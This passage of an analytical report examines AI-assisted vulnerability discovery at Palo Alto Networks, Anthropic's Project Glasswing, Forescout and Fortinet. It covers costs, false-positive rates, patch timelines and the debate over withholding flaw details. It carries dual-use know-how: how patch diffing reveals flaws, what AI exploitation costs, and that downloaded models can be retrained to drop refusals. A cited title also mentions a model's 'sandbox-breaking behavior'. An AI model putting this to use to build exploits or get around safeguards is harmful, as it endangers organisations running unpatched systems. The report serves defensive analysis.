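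The first scan may have cleared out flaws that had built up over many years, leaving fewer for later scans, which would fit the drop after May. But the numbers then levelled off at about ten a month, still more than twice what Klarich called usual. If few flaws remained, the batches should have kept shrinking towards the old level. Klarich said in May that the company was already rescanning its products with better instructions, which may have kept new findings coming. Newly written code also adds flaws. Four batches are too few to separate these causes, and batch size also depends on how quickly engineers finish fixes.

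Stronger evidence that serious flaws remained came in October, six months after the scanning began. *Palo Alto Networks Patches PAN-OS Zero-Day Exploited for Remote Code Execution* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that attackers had used a PAN-OS flaw against customers' firewalls before the company fixed it. Either the scans had missed the flaw or the company had found it and not yet released a fix. flyingpenguin notes that attackers had also used a different PAN-OS flaw in April, during the first scan.

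Most of the other autumn notices concerned code that the company did not write. Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2026-111497 Portfolio Status* (2026) covers a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression library, and its *CVE-2026-123633 Portfolio Status* (2026) covers two flaws in the web server NGINX. The company rated both critical. Klarich had advised organisations to scan the open-source software they rely on as well as their own code, and these flaws show why. However, they should not be counted among the flaws that the company's scans found in its own products.

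Even the company's own labels can mislead someone trying to make that count. Palo Alto Networks' *PAN-SA-2026-0015 Security Bulletin* (2026), from 25 November, is labeled "Discovered internally", but it covers flaws in open-source software that have their own CVEs, including one in the Linux kernel. The label may mean only that staff worked out which of the company's products the flaws affected. The next regular batch is due on 9 December.

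### Who found a flaw, and when customers could fix it

The names in an advisory rarely show whether AI found a flaw. Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2026-0273 PAN-OS* covers a June flaw that let an administrator run forbidden system commands. The company credits the payments company Visa, one named employee and an internal research team, but doesn't state what tools they used. If Visa and the internal team found the flaw separately, this was a case of rediscovery. Outsiders could then find at least some flaws before the company's scans do, and those outsiders could as easily be attackers as customers.

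The later batches also fell short of the promise made in May to provide a fix for every product that customers run. In August, Palo Alto Networks published five flaws in GlobalProtect, the app that connects an employee's computer to the VPN. As of mid-September, it did not expect a fix for version 6.0 of the app until 29 October, 78 days after publication. Users of version 6.3 on Linux had to wait until 17 September for fixes to three of the flaws. The September batch included another GlobalProtect flaw, and fixes for some versions were still weeks away.

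None of these GlobalProtect flaws scored above 5.9, so the risk was probably modest. But during the delay, customers had a public description of each flaw and no patch to install. In July the company also published three low-severity PAN-OS flaws without listing a fixed version in the older 10.2 line. Vendors often fix less urgent flaws later, and a scan that finds more of them adds to the backlog.

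Supporting many versions adds to the work of fixing a flaw. Palo Alto Networks listed 18 fixed versions of PAN-OS for its most serious July flaw, because customers run many releases and often can't move to the newest one quickly. A model may find a flaw in minutes, but engineers then have to correct it in each of those versions and check that the firewall still works.

### Other vendors

Microsoft offers the closest comparison. It credited its MDASH harness with about 12% of the flaws it fixed in May, whereas Klarich credited AI with most of Palo Alto Networks' batch. But Palo Alto Networks scanned its whole range of products, while the MDASH results came from selected parts of Windows and Microsoft's monthly total covers many other products. The difference therefore does not show that Palo Alto Networks had the better scanner. Fortinet has also tested AI models on its own code.

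A similar comparison for Cisco, SonicWall, Ivanti, F5 and CrowdStrike would require figures for how much code each company scanned, how many flaws it confirmed and how many of those AI found. Readers can't get these figures from patch announcements. For example, SecurityWeek reported that SonicWall fixed four flaws in its SMA1000 series in April, including one that could let a read-only administrator gain greater privileges. An AI model, a customer or a researcher working by hand could have found such a flaw. A month with few or no patches wouldn't show that a vendor wasn't scanning, either, since it might have found little or still be working on the fixes.

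The critical VPN flaws that Check Point and WatchGuard fixed in September also shouldn't be counted as AI discoveries. The fixes came five months after Project Glasswing began, and AI scanners had already proved able to search this kind of code, but neither fact establishes that AI found the flaws at either company. *Check Point Patches Critical VPN Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers could use Check Point's two flaws, CVE-2026-85102 and CVE-2026-85103, to run code remotely.

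## What restricted and public models can find: Project Glasswing and Forescout's tests

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders access to its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model had already found thousands of flaws in major operating systems and browsers. One flaw had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, and the model had turned a set of flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks. Anthropic decided that these abilities made a public release too dangerous and gave access to about 50 organisations instead.

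Several Project Glasswing partners make security products. Palo Alto Networks was a launch partner, and Schneier on Security also names CrowdStrike, which makes endpoint agents, along with Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) also lists Cisco, which sells firewalls. OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, through which Palo Alto Networks tested OpenAI's latest models in April and GPT-5.5-Cyber by May.

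### Why a head start may not be enough

Klarich describes the limits on these models as an attempt to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. The head start ends when attackers can get an equally good model, so customers need to have installed the fixes by then.

Suppose public models catch up with restricted ones after six months. A vendor finds a flaw in the first month and releases a fix at the end of the third. If a customer takes four months to install the fix, an attacker with a public model still has a month to find the flaw and use it.

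Finding flaws is the fastest step, and the later steps have sped up much less. In April, Klarich wrote that in less than three weeks the models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing, in which people attack a system to find its weak points. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw that an internal research model helped to find in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. Anthropic helped to patch it, but expects the fix could take months to reach machines already in use. For software like this, a head start of a few months might be too short even if the vendor finds the flaw on the first day.

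A fix could also leave customers who never install it worse off than if nobody had scanned the product. Klarich warned in April that every uninstalled patch becomes "a known, targetable vulnerability", since attackers can use patch diffing to find the flaw.

### What Glasswing has found and fixed

Project Glasswing's initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). In October, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws.

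Outsiders can check only a small part of that total. Anthropic reports some flaws to open-source projects and lists them in a public ledger, but the ledger doesn't include flaws that partners find and fix in their own products. If the 129,000 includes Anthropic's open-source findings, which numbered about 38,000 by early November, partners found the remaining 90,000 or so.

The table shows the open-source part at two dates. The September figures come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the November figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Garrity works at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data.

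| Open-source findings | Early September | Early November |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

In two months Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and marked 15 more as fixed. The 217 fixes are 0.6% of all the findings, but that is a harsh measure because most of the findings were not yet in the ledger. Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the findings in the ledger, excluding duplicates and withdrawn findings. This is still slightly below the 5% to 26% that Lbath and colleagues found for other bulk reports.

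The real number of fixes is probably higher than 217. Anthropic published the ledger on 22 May and didn't update it until early September, so a finding can stay marked as open long after someone has fixed it. VulnCheck counted 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Vendors usually publish a CVE when they have a fix, so many of these flaws have probably been fixed. Cornelißen compared VulnCheck's analysis with Anthropic's dashboard and concluded that some of the criticism is valid and some depends on a reading that Anthropic's figures don't support.

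Partners' own fixes could make a much bigger difference. Microsoft used to publish about 100 flaws in its monthly release. *There's only so much code*, a post on Cisco's security research blog (Dontje, 2026), reports 975 for September and 1,415 for October. These totals don't separate out the flaws that AI found, and Microsoft has its own scanner, MDASH, so the whole rise can't be credited to Glasswing. But they show that a large vendor can fix far more flaws in a month than the ledger records for all open-source projects combined since April, and that customers now have many more fixes to deal with.

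VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs, and it treats this as a sign that the findings were underwhelming. The low number could also mean that Glasswing worked, since the aim was to fix flaws before anyone attacked them. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how many of the 442 flaws attackers would have found on their own. The 1,654 duplicates might help to answer this. If other researchers had already reported many of them, rediscovery is common and the fixes were urgent. But the duplicates are no help if they are mostly flaws that Anthropic itself reported twice.

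Anthropic's stated accuracy rose from 90.8% to 94.2% over the same period. VulnCheck questions how the company counts duplicates and withdrawn findings. It's reasonable to count a duplicate as correct because it reports a real flaw, but it doesn't help a maintainer who already has the first report and must spend time reading the second.

Maintainers may soon do more of this reading. In October Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, which sends reports that no person has reviewed to open-source projects that ask for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Some of the 19 may still be ordinary bugs, and curl is only one project, but its maintainers rejected 56% of the reports, far more than an accuracy of 94.2% would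 suggest.

Access to the restricted models has widened too. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another access programme, CVP, to form three tiers, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The same month Anthropic recruited 11 firms to protect industrial systems. Wider access helps defenders who were not among the first 50, although attackers could steal the new accounts.

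### Were Palo Alto Networks' forecasts right?

Klarich made two forecasts about how long the head start would last. The first, on 17 April, was that models with deep cybersecurity abilities would become commonplace within six months, or by 17 October. The second, on 13 May, was that organisations had three to five months, or until some time between 13 August and 13 October, before "AI-driven exploits start to become the new norm". The second forecast's range ends four days before the first forecast's date, but it is about how attackers use AI tools rather than which tools people can get.

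Almost from the start, public models could do some of what Mythos Preview did. *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings with Public Models* describes how researchers tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, using a free coding agent, on projects where Mythos had found flaws. The models reproduced flaws in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD and in Botan, an encryption library. They only partly reproduced those in FFmpeg, which processes video, and wolfSSL. Opus 4.6 is older than the Opus 4.7 that Palo Alto Networks was testing by May, so for some flaws, those with access to Mythos may never have had a head start.

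But the researchers knew from Anthropic's announcement which projects contained serious flaws. Finding such flaws is much harder without that information.

A test from August avoids this problem. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes how Opus 4.6, running in an open-source harness, found one previously unreported flaw in a widely used media framework. The researcher had to help confirm it because the test machine had too little memory for the flaw to appear.

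Forescout, which sells tools for finding and isolating devices on a network, tested a much wider range of models earlier in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that there were 50, including commercial, open-source and underground models. A year earlier, 55% of models failed basic vulnerability research and 93% failed to develop an exploit. In 2026, every model completed the research tasks and half produced working exploits on their own. The two strongest were Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

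Forescout also used AI to find four new flaws in OpenNDS, software that shows a login page to visitors on a Wi-Fi network. Forescout's researchers had missed one of them when they examined the program by hand. However, every model produced a false positive in at least one run of the harder OpenNDS tests, according to Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* Cheap models did well on the basic tasks, and DeepSeek 3.2, another open model, completed the whole set for less than $0.70.

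None of these tests ran Mythos Preview and the public models on the same unfamiliar code, so they can't establish exactly when the public models caught up. They do indicate that public models could reproduce some of Mythos' findings by about spring, and could find new flaws in widely used software by August at the latest. They don't show that a public model could match Mythos' most difficult work, such as the Firefox attacks.

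The April forecast was therefore broadly right. By mid-October anyone could rent or download a model that finds and exploits real flaws, even if it didn't match Mythos in every respect.

The May forecast is harder to judge because Klarich didn't say what share of attacks would have to involve AI for AI use to count as the norm, and investigators often can't tell from an attack's traces whether a model helped write the exploit. The tests show that attackers could have used AI this way by October, but they don't show how many did.

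Meanwhile, the restricted models have improved. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased model had helped build by October. One takes over the Chrome browser after one click, and another runs code on a Linux machine without any user action. In November Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.2, which is better at finding bugs, and Fable 5.2, which has safeguards against misuse (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

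This continuing lead gives defenders another head start on the flaws that Mythos Preview missed, but it doesn't help with those it could already find in April. Once public models can find those too, customers without the fixes are exposed, however good the newest restricted model is.

### Ten network stacks in 90 hours

On 12 November Forescout published a larger test of what a team can do with generally available models on a small budget. Its researchers searched for vulnerabilities in ten TCP/IP stacks, the programs that let devices send and receive data over a network. Manufacturers build the same stacks into industrial controllers, medical devices and network equipment. An attacker can often reach this code without logging in, as with a VPN gateway's login page.

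*AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the researchers used Claude models together with existing security tools. Code scanners first flagged suspicious patterns using 32 rules, which the team had written from records of its earlier investigations. The rules covered memory errors and mistakes in handling data from the network. AI agents then checked whether an attacker could reach and exploit each piece of suspect code. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger the flaw, and the researchers could step in to guide it.

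The scan produced 362 findings, or 312 after the team removed duplicates. Testing and review confirmed 99 of them, of which 66 were new and 33 were already known. Forescout rated 52% of the new flaws as high or critical.

The other 213 candidates make up 68% of the total, more than twice the 30% false-alarm rate that Palo Alto Networks reported. The two figures aren't directly comparable. Palo Alto Networks may have counted only reports that had already passed some checks, and some of the 213 could be real flaws that Forescout's team couldn't trigger.

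The models themselves cost little. Inspecting the code cost $935, and the tests that ran the software brought the total to between $1,200 and $2,300. That is $12 to $23 for each confirmed flaw, or $18 to $35 for each new one. Sugue (2026), in *AI cuts networking flaw hunting to 90 hours*, gives a lower figure of $2.58 per finding because it divides the $935 by all 362 initial findings, including duplicates and false alarms.

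The main cost was probably people's time. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and the validation about 80. If one researcher did all 80 hours at a hypothetical $100 an hour, the validation would cost $8,000, several times as much as the models.

### Is nine months a fair comparison?

Forescout compares the 90 hours with about nine months of manual code analysis during Project Memoria, its study of TCP/IP stacks in 2020 and 2021. The nine months are the researchers' own estimate, according to *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026). If one person worked full time for those nine months, the analysis took roughly 1,500 hours, and the new method was about 17 times faster. If several people did, the saving was larger.

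The two projects differed in scope, however. Memoria covered 14 stacks and the new study covered ten, seven of which Memoria had already examined. The 90 hours also exclude time spent building the system, writing the rules, preparing test environments and refining the agents' instructions. The rules arguably draw on some of the nine months' work, because the team learned during Memoria which mistakes to look for.

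A vendor that already has such a system can ignore most of the setup work, which is done once and lets it scan many products, but an attacker starting from nothing has to count it. The comparison therefore exaggerates the saving on a first project. That saving is probably still large, because the manual method would be competitive only if setup took many weeks.

The scan also rediscovered only 40% of the flaws already known in these stacks. If those are the 33 known flaws among its findings, there were about 82 known flaws and it missed about 50, even though the team had written its rules from records of similar flaws, which should have made them easier to find. Any public descriptions of the old flaws in the models' training data would also have helped.

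The researchers also tested compiled programs. This cost about six times as much as reading source code and took twice as long. Reading the source code of one TCP/IP stack cost $94 on average, so a compiled stack would cost roughly $560. A whole firewall contains far more code and would cost more to scan, but few organised attackers would find the price a serious obstacle.

### Devices that no vendor will patch

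Forescout reported 54 of the 66 new flaws to vendors and maintainers. Siemens has confirmed that they affect building controllers in its APOGEE, Desigo and TALON lines, and other vendors are still investigating. The 12 flaws that Forescout did not report may include some in products that no longer have a vendor to fix them.

A fix for a TCP/IP stack has to pass through several companies. The stack's developer corrects the code, a firmware supplier includes the new version, the device's manufacturer tests and releases an update, and the owner installs it. Even if the stack's developer has published a fix, nobody will build it into the device's firmware once the manufacturer has closed down or discontinued the product.

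In the invented example of the hospital firewall, no fix would be released, so that row would stay empty. Before AI scanning, the hospital might have kept the firewall for years without being attacked, because few people had time to study an old product. At the prices in Forescout's study, searching an old product for flaws costs less than replacing it.

Coordinated disclosure doesn't work well here either. A researcher with no vendor to contact can publish the flaw, which alerts both owners and attackers, or keep quiet and risk someone else finding it. Forescout's *Project Memoria Lookback Report* describes this happening after some suppliers patched flaws in shared stacks without telling anyone. Other companies therefore went on selling devices that contained the flaws, and researchers rediscovered them "again and again".

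Forescout's *Project Memoria* estimates that the 104 flaws it covers affected more than 500 vendors and 250,000 products, so no single vendor can warn every owner of an affected device.

Forescout advises owners to put unsupported devices in a tightly controlled part of the network and to switch off services they don't need, such as remote administration pages. It also suggests that buyers ask how long the manufacturer will support a product before buying it. Forescout's chief executive argues that containing risk should come before patching. The company sells products for that, but the owner of a device with no patch has few other choices. Isolating an old firewall or VPN gateway makes it useless, so replacing it is usually the only safe option.

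### What attackers could do with the same models

Anyone could use the models in Forescout's November study, and a single criminal could afford the cost. But the study also relied on the researchers' expertise. They had spent years studying embedded software, wrote the rules from their own records and guided some of the tests. Daniel dos Santos, the company's vice president of research, said AI had shortened the work of expert researchers without removing the need for them. The study is therefore strong evidence about skilled attackers, such as state intelligence services, and weaker evidence about beginners.

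Attackers may also not need to find new flaws. After attacks on supermarket refrigeration systems in France, Zaltzman (2026), in *Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes*, tested whether an AI agent could reproduce three known flaws in Danfoss refrigeration controllers. The title suggests that the agent took half an hour to get from the firmware to full control of a device. Zaltzman's colleagues at the security company Claroty had discovered the flaws, so they already knew that the attack was possible, as would an attacker who had just read a vendor's advisory.

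In September, Forescout used Claude to adapt an attack on an industrial controller to another device. The attack uses a flaw that has been public since 2021. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the test showed how AI could make such an attack easier, but that significant obstacles remained to repeating it without human guidance.

Another obstacle is that a commercial model's safeguards may make it refuse to help with an exploit, although it is unclear how much this would slow an attacker. Anthropic said in November that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 were as strong as before, even though the model blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. If so, most of what the older version blocked was harmless. Safeguards do much less on models like Kimi K2.5, because people who download a model can retrain it to stop refusing.

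The Forescout results also allow a rough estimate of how many flaws a scan leaves for attackers to find. The scan found 40% of the known flaws. If it also found 40% of all the flaws in the ten stacks, its 99 confirmed findings imply a total of about 250. People and AI together have found about 148, which would leave roughly 100 undiscovered. The true number could be higher, because the rules probably helped the scan more with the known flaws than with the rest. It could also be lower, because Memoria had not covered three of the stacks, so nobody may have looked for many of the new flaws before.

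## Fortinet releases fixes first and details later

Attackers usually have only a product's firmware, while its maker can also read the source code. In 2026, the firewall maker Fortinet explored this difference by giving AI models its firmware first and its source code later. It used Claude Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and models running on its own computers. Fortinet Japan's *AI時代における倫理的かつ責任ある製品開発と脆弱性開示、フォーティネットの製品セキュリティポリシーを解説* (2026) is an abridged translation of the company's English post of 30 June about the results.

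### Testing with and without source code

In the firmware tests, Fortinet imitated an outside attacker. Several AI agents built a threat model, a description of how the product works and where someone could attack it. They then reviewed the code for weaknesses, used the threat model to discard false findings and tried to exploit the rest on running systems.

The agents found few exploitable flaws, though Fortinet doesn't give a number. Fortinet judged their threat models better than any it had seen, including those its own staff had developed over several years. The AI models were also very good at comparing firmware versions and building proof-of-concept exploits for flaws Fortinet had already fixed. The company concluded that current AI models gave attackers little help in finding new flaws but a significant advantage against customers who had not installed old fixes. It expects this to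 change very quickly once anyone can download models with the same abilities.

Fortinet then gave the models its source code and ran more than 100 tests on 30 product families. About 40% of the findings were real vulnerabilities and 30% were false positives. The other 30% were what Fortinet calls best-practice issues, such as weak spots that another defence keeps attackers from exploiting. For example, one part of a firewall may not check the length of messages, but receive only messages that another part has already checked. Fortinet said it would deal with these issues too, which is sensible because a later change elsewhere in the program could turn such a weak spot into a vulnerability.

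Palo Alto Networks also reported a false-positive rate of roughly 30%, but it did not say how it counted best-practice issues. At Fortinet's rates, engineers have to review 250 findings to find 100 real flaws. Fortinet's staff reviewed every finding by hand before dismissing it as false, to avoid discarding a real flaw.

Fortinet spent about $540 per real flaw on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. That is more than 20 times what Forescout paid per confirmed flaw in its study of TCP/IP stacks. Fortinet's products are much larger than a TCP/IP stack, and Forescout had narrowed its search with rules from earlier work. In an earlier post, Fortinet wrote that it already used three static analysis tools and up to ten tools that test running software, so the easier flaws may have been gone. At that rate, 100 real flaws would cost $54,000 in tokens, and the staff time to check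 and fix them would probably cost far more.

The difference between the two sets of tests suggests that having the source code greatly helps a vendor find flaws. A flaw in a released product's source code is normally also in its firmware, so the models probably missed many of the same flaws in the firmware tests. One reason is that a compiler, which turns source code into machine code, discards the programmers' comments and usually the names they gave to functions and data. For example, if a comment says that a password page relies on an earlier check, a model with the source code can look for that check and notice that it is missing, while a model with only the firmware first has to work out what the page is for.

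This was not a controlled comparison, however. Fortinet doesn't report how many firmware tests it ran or whether they covered the same 30 product families. It also benefits if people conclude that outsiders find little in its products. Forescout tested compiled programs at about six times the cost of reading source code, so for small programs, lacking source code may mainly make testing more expensive.

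### How a fix reveals a flaw

When a vendor releases a fix, it also gives attackers information about the flaw. In patch diffing, an attacker unpacks the firmware from before and after the fix, then uses a tool to match the functions in the two versions and list those that differ. Most of the differences are unrelated to security, because an update usually also contains new features and ordinary corrections. The attacker therefore looks for changes that are typical of a security fix. For example, if a new check rejects some kinds of input, those inputs strongly suggest how to attack the old version.

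The last password page of the invented VPN gateway accepted a new password from anyone. In the fixed version, that page also checks that the user completed the text-message step. Someone who compares the versions can see that the old page lacked this check. They have to understand only one changed page instead of the whole gateway. A model that could not find the flaw in the old firmware might well find it this way, which would explain why Fortinet's models did so much better with fixed flaws than with new ones.

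Fortinet's earlier post claimed that AI can compare versions in seconds and easily reverse-engineer patches. By November the company was warning that attackers with AI tools could build a working exploit from a patch "in hours or days, rather than weeks", according to *Fortinet Product Fixes Include AI Security Testing* (gHale, 2026).

Fortinet published no success rate or cost to support these statements. Neither the success rates reported for Palo Alto Networks' models and Microsoft's MDASH nor Claroty's half-hour test measures how often a model can produce a working exploit from two versions of a product without an explanation.

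Fortinet's own test doesn't answer this question either, because its models built exploits for known flaws and may have had published descriptions to work from. A vendor can slow attackers down by withholding descriptions if the models needed them, but withholding achieves much less if the two firmware versions were enough.

Data on real attacks can't settle this either. Fortinet's threat researchers found that attackers were exploiting flaws within 24 to 48 hours in critical outbreaks, compared with an average of 4.76 days in 2024. Outbreaks include only flaws that attackers exploited, so these times are shorter than for a typical flaw. The attackers may also have had public details, and the figures do not separate those who used AI from those who did not. Fortinet published the figures before Anthropic announced Mythos and expects the time to exploitation to keep falling towards zero.

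### The October updates and the November advisories

Fortinet had released updates for five products by the morning of 22 October, when Schouten (2026) wrote about them for a Dutch reseller in *Fortinet brengt hardening-release uit voor vijf producten en reageert op PHP2shell*. The updates covered FortiOS, the operating system of Fortinet's firewalls; FortiManager, which manages the firewalls; FortiAnalyzer, which analyses their logs; FortiMail, which filters email; and FortiAuthenticator, which checks users' identities.

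*Fortinet patches critical FortiOS flaws found with AI help* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AI models helped to find the flaws and people validated them. Fortinet told customers how severe the flaws were (critical and high) and which versions to install. It withheld the technical details until 10 November, which gave customers at least 19 days to upgrade.

Fortinet had reported the first results of its source-code tests 16 weeks before the October updates. If any of the October flaws were among those results, customers were exposed for those 16 weeks to a flaw that Fortinet knew about. Outsiders could have found it too. Fortinet wrote in its earlier post that it had itself found 68% of the flaws it disclosed over two years, so others found about a third.

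On 10 November Fortinet published 89 advisories covering 98 CVEs, 18 of them critical and 76 high-severity, according to a count quoted by Bailey (2026) in *CVE-2026-126259*. gHale and CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans les produits Fortinet* (2026) both list 46 advisories. The French list omits FortiMail, FortiClient and FortiAuthenticator, which may explain the difference.

Either number is far above normal. The Czech research network CESNET reported 11 Fortinet flaws for September (*Fortinet opravuje 11 zraniteľností v rôznych produktoch*) and 14 for October (*Fortinet opravuje 14 zraniteľností v 8 produktoch*). The November total was seven to nine times as large.

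AI models helped to find "many" of the 98 flaws, according to *Fortinet Patches Nearly 100 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026), and Bailey notes that several advisories credit Fortinet's staff working with a model. But AI did not find them all. An outside researcher found the most serious flaw in FortiClient, the program that connects a laptop to the VPN. If Fortinet's usual methods and outside researchers supplied about as many flaws as in September or October, the AI tests account for around 85 of the 98. Some of the 89 advisories concern products outside the October updates, such as FortiClient, although *Followup* (Schouten, 2026) presents the advisories as the details of that release.

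The table shows five of the critical flaws, with the scores that Bailey reports.

| CVE | Product | What an attacker could do | What the attack depends on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-126253 | FortiOS | Insert false routing updates | Access to an adjacent network | 9.3 |
| CVE-2026-126259 | FortiOS | Run commands as the top administrator | Certain cluster or autoscale settings | 9.0 |
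| CVE-2026-126147 | FortiMail | Run code without logging in | Network access to the mail gateway | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-126148 | FortiMail | Run commands without logging in | Network access to version 7.6 or 8.0 | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-121529 | FortiClient | Run code on the user's computer | The user visiting a malicious web page | 9.1 |

CVE-2026-126253 is in the FortiOS service for OSPF (Open Shortest Path First), a protocol routers use to tell each other which networks they can reach. An organisation can require its routers to prove their identity before they exchange updates. This flaw could let an attacker bypass that requirement and send false updates, which can cut off part of a network or divert its traffic through a machine the attacker controls. It looks like a protocol or logic bug.

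CVE-2026-126259 affects firewalls that work in a group so that one can take over if another fails. The firewalls exchange messages to stay synchronized, and FortiOS accepted some of these messages without checking who had sent them. Fortinet's staff found this flaw with Claude Mythos, according to an automated summary in cvemon's *CVE-2026-126259* (2026). Its score in the table is 9.0, lower than the OSPF flaw's, but it gives an attacker full control of the firewall. Its score on cvemon is 9.8, so sorting the flaws by score could give a different order depending on the source.

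A third critical flaw in FortiOS was in the service for another routing protocol, BGP. Security NEXT's *「FortiOS」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) describes it as a mistake in shortening a number, which could let a router already set up as a partner spread invalid route information. An attacker would probably have to control that router first.

### The case for withholding details

Carl Windsor, Fortinet's chief information security officer, argues that the time between disclosure and attack keeps shrinking. An attacker who reads that a flaw lets unauthenticated cluster messages through can go straight to the code that handles those messages. Without that hint, the attacker has to examine every change in the update. Customers who upgrade before the details are published are protected by the time the attack becomes easy.

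Other changes in the same update make security fixes harder for attackers to find. If Fortinet also corrected some best-practice issues in October, several of the changes that looked like security fixes would have led attackers to code they could not exploit. But an update with dozens of real fixes also gives attackers more chances to find one.

Details of a flaw in FortiSIEM, which collects and analyses security records from across a network, came out soon after the fix in the same month. Fortinet fixed the flaw on 14 October, and within a week the security company Horizon3.ai had published proof-of-concept code, according to *PoC Released for Critical FortiSIEM RCE Flaw* (Delgado, 2026). If Horizon3.ai discovered the flaw itself, it may have had the code ready before the fix, so the week is not a reliable measure of how long an attacker would need. But once the code was public, anyone who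 could run it had a head start in attacking customers who had not upgraded.

Fortinet announced that the October updates were urgent, named the products and gave a date for releasing the details. This approach depends on customers taking an unexplained warning seriously. Zorz thinks the announcement may have received less attention than usual because PHP2Shell had caused chaos the same week. PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in the PHP programming language that did not affect the five products.

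### The case against

Administrators can't easily decide what to upgrade first when they don't know what the flaws are. Suppose a hospital group has 40 Fortinet firewalls, including six with the vulnerable cluster settings, and has time to upgrade ten before 10 November. If its administrators knew about the cluster flaw, they could upgrade all six and four others. If they chose ten at random, they would on average protect only one or two of the six.

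Fortinet advised customers to upgrade internet-facing systems first. This is good general advice, but it does not show administrators which firewalls have the vulnerable settings. Administrators also need a reason to interrupt a hospital's network, and an explanation of what an intruder could do is more persuasive to a manager than the word "critical".

Withholding details also leaves customers who can't upgrade quickly without a specific workaround. In October Fortinet recommended general measures, such as allowing administrators to log in only from trusted addresses and requiring two-factor authentication. These do not stop someone from sending false cluster messages. After 10 November, customers could learn to keep cluster messages on isolated connections, and Bailey pointed them to a virtual patch for the flaw. For the FortiSIEM flaw, whose details were public, CESNET passed on a workaround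 that limits access to one network service.

Releasing fixes before details is hard to reconcile with Fortinet's earlier advice. In a post from before the summer, the company told customers to "mitigate first and patch later" because attackers would reverse-engineer patches so quickly. It recommended virtual patches and, where those were unavailable, clearly defined workarounds. A customer can install a virtual patch without knowing what it blocks, but a workaround usually reveals something about the flaw, and attackers can study either one.

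The other objection is that the most dangerous attackers don't need the details. Windsor concedes that "the fixes themselves reveal where changes were made". A state intelligence service could have started comparing the old and new versions on the day the updates came out, while other makers of intrusion-detection tools did not know what to look for. AI also reduces the skill needed for this comparison, known as patch diffing, so withholding details stops fewer attackers than it used to.

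The benefit of the delay therefore depends mainly on how quickly customers upgrade. A hospital that upgrades every firewall within 19 days benefits because it never needs to know which flaw was the most urgent. If it needs three months, it gets only a short postponement and spends those 19 days upgrading firewalls in the wrong order. Fortinet could have told customers to upgrade clustered firewalls first without explaining the flaw, but attackers would then have known to examine the cluster code first.

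Fortinet will not fix the OSPF or cluster flaw in FortiOS 7.0, or the worst FortiMail flaw in FortiMail 7.2, so more time to patch does not help owners of those versions. They have to move to a newer version, and until they do, they are using a product with a published critical flaw and no patch.

Fortinet avoids the problem in services it runs itself. It fixed FortiMail Cloud on 5 October, 36 days before it published the details. Customers had nothing to install, and outsiders had no new firmware to compare with the old.

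### What the lack of known attacks can show

Bailey reports that, as of 11 November, Fortinet listed none of the flaws in the 89 advisories as known to be exploited. The period up to that date includes the 19 days when attackers had the updates but not the details, and the first day after publication. cvemon's entry on the cluster flaw, which includes material from late November, also lists no attacks.

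The entry quotes an automated-looking social media post from 28 November warning of public exploit code for the cluster flaw. The post is a weak source because it also says no fix is listed, although Fortinet had released one. If the exploit code is real and works, it appeared at least 37 days after the updates and 18 days after the details. That would be much longer than the week between the fix and the public proof of concept for FortiSIEM. But the two flaws differ in difficulty, and a criminal or an intelligence service would not normally publish its exploit.

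No attacks are known, so criminals probably did not exploit these flaws on a large scale straight after the updates. Such attacks usually hit many organisations at once, and some of them notice. A few careful intrusions are much harder to rule out because they may go undetected.

Reports of attacks can also take many months to appear. In January 2026, Fortinet fixed CVE-2025-25249, which let attackers run code on some of its products without logging in. *Fortinet Code Execution Flaw Exploited in PivotC2 RAT Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 10 September that attackers were using the flaw to install a remote-control program. The attacks may have started long before that report or only shortly before it, but anyone who looked for reports in the spring could easily have concluded that attackers were ignoring the flaw. By comparison, only about six weeks passed between the October updates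 and early December.

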